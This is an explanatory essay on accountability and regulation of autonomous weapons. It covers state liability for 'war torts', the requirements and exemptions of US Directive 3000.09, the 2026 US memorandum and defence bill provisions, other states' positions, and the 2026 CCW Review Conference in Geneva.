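Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, has proposed making states liable for "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the responsible party owes compensation. In a 2016 article on autonomous weapons, she argued that they could cause serious violations of humanitarian law without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that the state using them should then be liable. In *War Torts* (2022), she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm caused by lawful attacks.

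The villagers would still have to prove a serious violation under the 2016 proposal. Under the broader version, they would mainly have to show that the state's attack caused their losses, and would not need to prove what the operator was thinking or obtain the software's secret test results.

Liability could also make states more careful. Suppose a state expected ten such strikes a year, with 14 deaths each, and had to pay $100,000 per death. It would owe $14 million a year, so a second camera system that cost $5 million a year and prevented half the deaths would save the state a net $2 million. But if the system cost $8 million, a government that looked only at the money would not buy it, although it would save 70 lives a year. Compensation therefore cannot replace the duty to take precautions.

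Critics could also object that a rich state might treat the payments as a fee for killing civilians, or that states would hide strikes to avoid claims. Proving who fired a missile can be difficult when both sides use similar weapons. The biggest obstacle is that states would have to agree to pay for harm that the law now allows them to cause, and few have an obvious reason to. A government could start with a national fund that pays civilians without requiring proof of fault. This would be less ambitious than an international system, but the government would not need its enemies' consent.

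### A supply robot hits a pedestrian

Simpler versions of the same questions arise if a self-driving UGV carrying water to the platoon runs over a woman on a dark road. Nobody attacked her, so the war crime of directing an attack against civilians does not apply. Article 57 still requires the state to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, which would include supply runs.

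A log of the vehicle's speed, camera images and commands would show whether the vehicle detected her and whether the dispatcher could have stopped it. If the dispatcher was watching five vehicles at once, investigators should ask who decided on that number. Tracking is easier to test here than in the bus case, because engineers can put a dummy on a road and see whether the UGV brakes.

Her family might even have a better chance of compensation than the families of the bus passengers. The US Foreign Claims Act, for example, allows payments for many accidents that American forces cause abroad but excludes harm from combat. An ordinary road accident would normally qualify, though officials might reject the claim if the UGV was under fire.

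The case is much more serious if the army had configured the software not to stop for people. The army might have a military reason for this, since enemy soldiers could otherwise capture a UGV by standing in front of it. But whoever chose that setting would have known that the vehicle could hit a civilian on the road, and would be more to blame than an operator who honestly mistook a bus for a troop carrier.

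## National rules and the treaty talks

Each army decides for itself how many supply robots one dispatcher may watch, and whether a gun may fire before anyone has approved the target. Governments have been meeting in Geneva since 2014 to discuss rules for weapons that select their own targets. Until they agree, national policies are the nearest thing to specific rules, and the American policy is probably the most detailed published by any major military power.

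### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense issued the current version of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in 2023. The department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, but a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to report and explain any change to the defence committees within 30 days.

The US directive requires designers to make weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. An army could therefore have a person choose each target but let software time the shot. Because the directive sets no minimum level, two officials could reach opposite conclusions about whether the same drone complies.

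The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, although people often assume it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase was not in the 2012 version, and it is not in the 2023 version either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person exercises the required judgement by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

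Pentagon officials describe their practice as stricter than the directive requires. One told Bloomberg in June 2026, in a report carried by NDTV, that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This may well be true of current practice, but the department could change that practice without violating the directive.

A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if its operator selects one target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A type of target, such as a model of tank, is too broad. If a platoon leader orders a drone to attack the three trucks now on the north road, the drone is semi-autonomous, but it would be autonomous if the order were to attack any truck of that make. Certain missiles that find their target after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will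 be in view when the seeker switches on.

The testing requirements are more concrete. Engineers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. The weapon must complete its attack within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request input from an operator. A drone that has lost its link can't request input, so it would have to break off.

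The department sets no maximum error rate, though. It commits to reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and it lists minimum thresholds of reliability among its research priorities. After a software update, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work and run extra tests on any new operating state (roughly, a new mode of behaviour). Retraining a network on new pictures might make the software much worse in snow without creating a new operating state. Officials must also monitor whether changes in the design or the surroundings call for more tests.

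### Senior review and its exemptions

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three each time. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

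Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from this review. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed uncrewed vehicles are also exempt, as are autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force. The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on equipment ("materiel"). The United States therefore permits autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC would ban, only after a senior review or with a waiver.

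The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but the general duties to test the weapon, review its legality and design it for human judgement remain. The waiver matters because the senior review is the main point at which people outside the programme can refuse approval. Under the defence authorization act for 2026, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver. It must also report to the defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

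DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the Defense Department has been largely unforthcoming about which weapons have gone through its review, and senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed any lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a bad design. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revised directive showed the department was serious about having a review process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems.

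### When a supply vehicle gets a gun

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, even if they drive themselves. It has no special rule for a supply vehicle that an army later arms, but its general categories largely determine how such a vehicle is treated.

| What the vehicle does | Probable status | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drives itself and carries ammunition | Unarmed platform, outside the directive | None |
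| Carries a gun that a person aims and fires, with software to spot targets | Semi-autonomous weapon | None |
| Shoots down attacking drones by itself while an operator can stop it | Supervised autonomous weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle | None |
| Selects and fires at enemy soldiers | Autonomous weapon | Before development and again before fielding |

The first change makes it a duty to test the weapon, train its operators and review its legality. Thousands of safe supply runs would provide good evidence about the driving software but almost none about the gun. This directive also gave the engineers who chose the supply vehicle's cameras and radio link no reason to ask whether an operator could see a target well enough to judge it.

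Moving from the second row to the fourth might take only a software update. The army would still need a senior review, because weapons with both modes and autonomous modifications of existing weapons both count as autonomous. Senior commanders in the field are not allowed to make such a modification without approval. A unit under attack might be tempted to make it anyway, particularly if jamming had made its armed vehicle useless.

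The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is the hardest to apply. It is meant for attacks on objects such as drones, not on people, but a soldier might ride a motorcycle towards the vehicle. If the software of a gun defending the vehicle classifies the motorcycle as the target, the army could claim the exemption even though firing would kill the rider. Reviewers should presumably treat such a gun as a weapon that targets people, but the directive contains no explicit rule on this.

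These are American rules, so they do not bind Ukraine, where units have already armed some of their ground vehicles.

### The April targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which the US armed forces decide what to fire at. The document is unclassified, but the latest publicly available edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg's journalists saw the new edition and described it in the June report.

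A chapter on the future considers moving from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones in which AI initiates them and a person monitors. According to the chapter, the speed of war and the progress of other countries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The document also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply any. An appendix makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, whatever automated tools they use.

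A chapter about the future does not authorise anyone to field a weapon, and the directive's reviews still apply. Nor does the chapter contradict the Pentagon's assurance that a person is always in the loop, which describes current practice. But doctrine shapes what officers train for and what they ask engineers to build. If people move from approving each strike (in the loop) to monitoring strikes and intervening when necessary (on the loop), a strike will go ahead when a tired monitor misses a mistake.

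### NSPM-11 and the missing revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), it ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. Regular review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but it also gives each administration a chance every year to loosen the rules.

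The memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. According to Small Wars Journal, the annual review is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. That aim is narrower than protecting human judgement over each attack, because a weapon can respect the chain of command while carrying out a commander's careless order.

The passage on accountability is also narrower than it sounds. In both summaries, commanders are accountable for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy. That would not help establish who is accountable for the deaths of 14 passengers on a foreign road.

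In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the dangers and asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly-fire incidents. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are reason to take the friendly-fire concern seriously. Gallego also warned that an enemy might trigger an incident by manipulating a system that the US had fielded too quickly, and that host countries might then restrict American forces' access to bases.

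The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a revised directive. It may have missed the deadline, or finished a text and kept it private, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until the Pentagon publishes a revision, nobody outside the government can say whether the new text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" or expands the exemptions.

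In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic would not let its models power fully autonomous weapons because, its chief executive said, the models were not reliable enough. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, and its existing directive allows fully autonomous weapons after review, so Anthropic's terms were stricter than government policy. NSPM-11 now requires contracts that stop any company from disabling a system or preventing its use. There is a reasonable case for this, since the public did not elect Anthropic to decide how the army fights. But the government could defend removing a company's veto more easily if it had first written down a clear limit of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon is not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

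### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could put such a limit into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. The bill would urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, but it would also write the duty to exercise appropriate human judgement into law and explain more of what that duty involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind each target.

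The committee also wants a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which may be the most useful provision for measuring reliability. In the hypothetical bus strike, operators had already caught two mislabelled buses, and a repository would have let the ministry and other units see those errors. However, testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

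The committee's text largely follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from two Democrats (Coons and Reed, 2026). The bill defines two "levels of human judgment". A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to life, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. The levels describe how dangerous a failure would be, and their definitions do not specify what an operator must do at either level.

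Coons and Reed's bill deals more directly with weapons that nobody supervises continuously. The defence secretary could exempt such a weapon from the bill's main requirements after reviewing it and finding it safer and more reliable for its purpose than supervised alternatives. The secretary would then have to notify the congressional defence committees, any one of which could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. A separate clause would still forbid lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgement. The bill usefully requires a comparison between unsupervised and supervised weapons, but the result would depend on the test conditions. The supervised weapon would look worse if testers gave its operator only nine seconds and a poor picture.

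Unarmed platforms would stay exempt, so the bill would leave self-driving supply vehicles where the directive does.

The House Armed Services Committee's version mainly tells the Pentagon to update its policy and defers more to its judgement. In the full Senate, a vote to take up the committee's bill failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, short of the 60 votes needed, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported in November that work was under way on a version both chambers could accept, but no final text appears to have been published by early December.

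The provisions could return even if negotiators drop them. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig expects Jack Reed, one of the two sponsors, to be in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027 (*Defense Readout*, 2026).

Congress is also deciding whether to support a new Autonomous Warfare Command, through which Defence Secretary Hegseth wants to unite the services' drone programmes. Under the Senate committee's proposal, a robotics command of this kind would develop training and doctrine, so it could influence how many machines one person supervises. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes a one-sentence mission statement about building uncrewed systems quickly, cheaply and in large numbers, which does not mention human judgement. One sentence cannot cover everything, but if superiors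 judge the command by numbers and cost, it will have little incentive to assign more people to each machine. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that the House committee's chairman had signalled difficulties for the plan.

### Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person could provide this by supervising the weapon live or by setting its limits beforehand. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, adds procedures such as appointing senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the organisation. The wording of British policy is closer to that of the states seeking a treaty, but a commander who set the limits and launched a weapon could satisfy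 it in much the same way as an American commander could satisfy US policy. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, published by 72news.ru, gives one line to a Financial Times report that Britain might allow AI to choose targets, which is far too little to establish a change of policy.

China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not propose to ban developing them. Its position paper that year described such weapons as meeting all of these conditions: they would act without human control throughout, nobody could stop them once they had started, and they would learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon. A drone that an operator could switch off would seem to fall outside the description, so the ban might have covered almost nothing that anyone planned to build.

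Russia has argued for years that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide how its forces control their weapons. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it objected even to discussing "meaningful human control", arguing that the phrase has no basis in law and politicises the debate. The phrase has no basis in existing treaties, but the talks are meant to decide whether to add to them.

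Ukraine has the strongest practical reason to want freedom to use autonomous weapons, since Russian jamming keeps cutting the links to its drones. Yet the Ukrainian news site LB.ua lists it among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol on these weapons. A protocol that regulated them without banning them might still permit last-mile guidance against a truck that a person has chosen, and Ukrainian civilians would benefit from any limit that Russia observed.

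### The wording dispute in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members add separate protocols for particular weapons, such as the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that all the others support.

Supporters of new rules mostly favour prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, as the ICRC has proposed. This would let states keep the automatic guns that protect ships without allowing every autonomous weapon. Governments still have to agree on which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate, and an army might describe a weapon that attacks people as one that attacks vehicles.

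For the weapons that remain legal, many states want to require "context-appropriate human judgment and control" from a weapon's design through its use. More than 70 supported a binding standard of this kind at the March 2026 session, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary on the American position. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

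The main US objection is that no single standard can suit every weapon and situation. A system that shoots down drones over a base may need less human input at the moment of firing than an attack drone over a city. This would be a strong argument against requiring a person to approve every shot, but it is weaker against a standard with "context-appropriate" in its name, which already allows for such differences.

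The disagreement is therefore mostly about the word "control". Unlike good faith and care, which describe a person's attitude, control describes what that person is able to do. The operator who approved the strike on the bus after nine seconds may have acted in good faith and with as much care as the time allowed, but hardly controlled the attack in any useful sense.

American delegates also argue that fixed standards would handicap their forces against enemies who observe none. This is a real disadvantage if the enemy's weapons are faster because nobody has to approve them. A standard that varied with the situation would reduce it. The United States already accepts some handicap of this kind by reviewing and testing its weapons whether or not its enemies do.

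Their remaining argument is that humanitarian law already requires human judgement and holds people accountable for the results. But all four parties in the bus case were people, and quite possibly none of them had committed a crime. A duty to maintain control would give an investigator something more definite to check, such as whether the commander had given the operator enough time. The Lieber Institute's commentators, who are broadly sympathetic to flexibility, also conclude that the American standard could become a formality without additions such as minimum review procedures and stricter control for high-risk functions.

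The US government has also made a humanitarian argument. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, it said that automated target identification and engagement could let weapons strike more accurately, with less risk to civilians. This might be true of some weapons. But the argument supports testing and regulating them more than it supports having no new rules, because the benefit depends on accuracy that must be shown.

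### How many states want a treaty

Published counts of supporters measure support for different things. About 30 countries have called for a pre-emptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reports that more than 100 wanted a new treaty at the November conference, but many of these would accept regulation of some weapons. The largest count is the 163 states that supported a resolution in October 2026 in the United Nations General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, which could be less than a binding treaty.

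The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no state can veto its resolutions. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. Russia voted against both. These votes show that most governments want the subject addressed, but the resolutions are not binding, so a government can vote for one without having to change any of its weapons. How a state acts in the Geneva talks, where its agreement could lead to rules that bind it, is better evidence of what it will accept.

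States that want a treaty worry about accountability, machines failing in use, and whether autonomous weapons can comply with the rules of distinction and proportionality. They also think time is short. After the November conference, Stop Killer Robots pointed out that governments had been discussing the subject for 13 years while armies used the technology more and more.

### The November Review Conference

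The Geneva experts' mandate ended in 2026. In September they agreed on elements for a possible instrument. Because they decided by consensus, any government present could have blocked the agreement, so the elements had to be acceptable to the United States and Russia as well as to the states seeking a treaty. That makes them a useful minimum, though probably a modest one.

The CCW's members then met for their Seventh Review Conference from 16 to 20 November and negotiated into the following morning. According to Anews, they gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend its legal status. The group could recommend a binding protocol or something weaker, such as a political declaration, which would state what governments intend to do without making a breach unlawful.

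The result was a compromise between a large group of states that wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty and a few that did not. LB.ua, again citing the Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stricter limits and dragged out the negotiations, and that the United States also opposed binding rules. The American delegation had argued for its own wording and offered alternatives, while Russia had long denied that new rules were needed.

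Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. She admitted that the agreement fell short of Secretary-General António Guterres's goal for states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots complained that the agreement set out no clear path to a binding treaty.

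Nakamitsu's view is fair if the comparison is with the previous decade, because governments have moved from discussing elements to drafting an instrument. But the states that blocked a binding mandate in November can block one again in 2028. The two years will help only if some of those states change their positions, or if the text becomes specific enough that a declaration would still influence how armies write their own rules.

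Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, without needing consensus. Governments did this in 1997 for anti-personnel mines and in 2008 for cluster munitions, after talks in the CCW had failed to produce a ban on either. The resulting treaties set much stronger rules, but the United States and Russia joined neither. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way might bind a hundred countries but few of those most likely to build the weapons.

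Governments can also withdraw from binding rules. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared a Russian attack, and Ukraine announced that it would leave too. A government that had promised to keep people in control of its weapons might reconsider under a similar threat, especially if jamming had cut its operators off from their drones.
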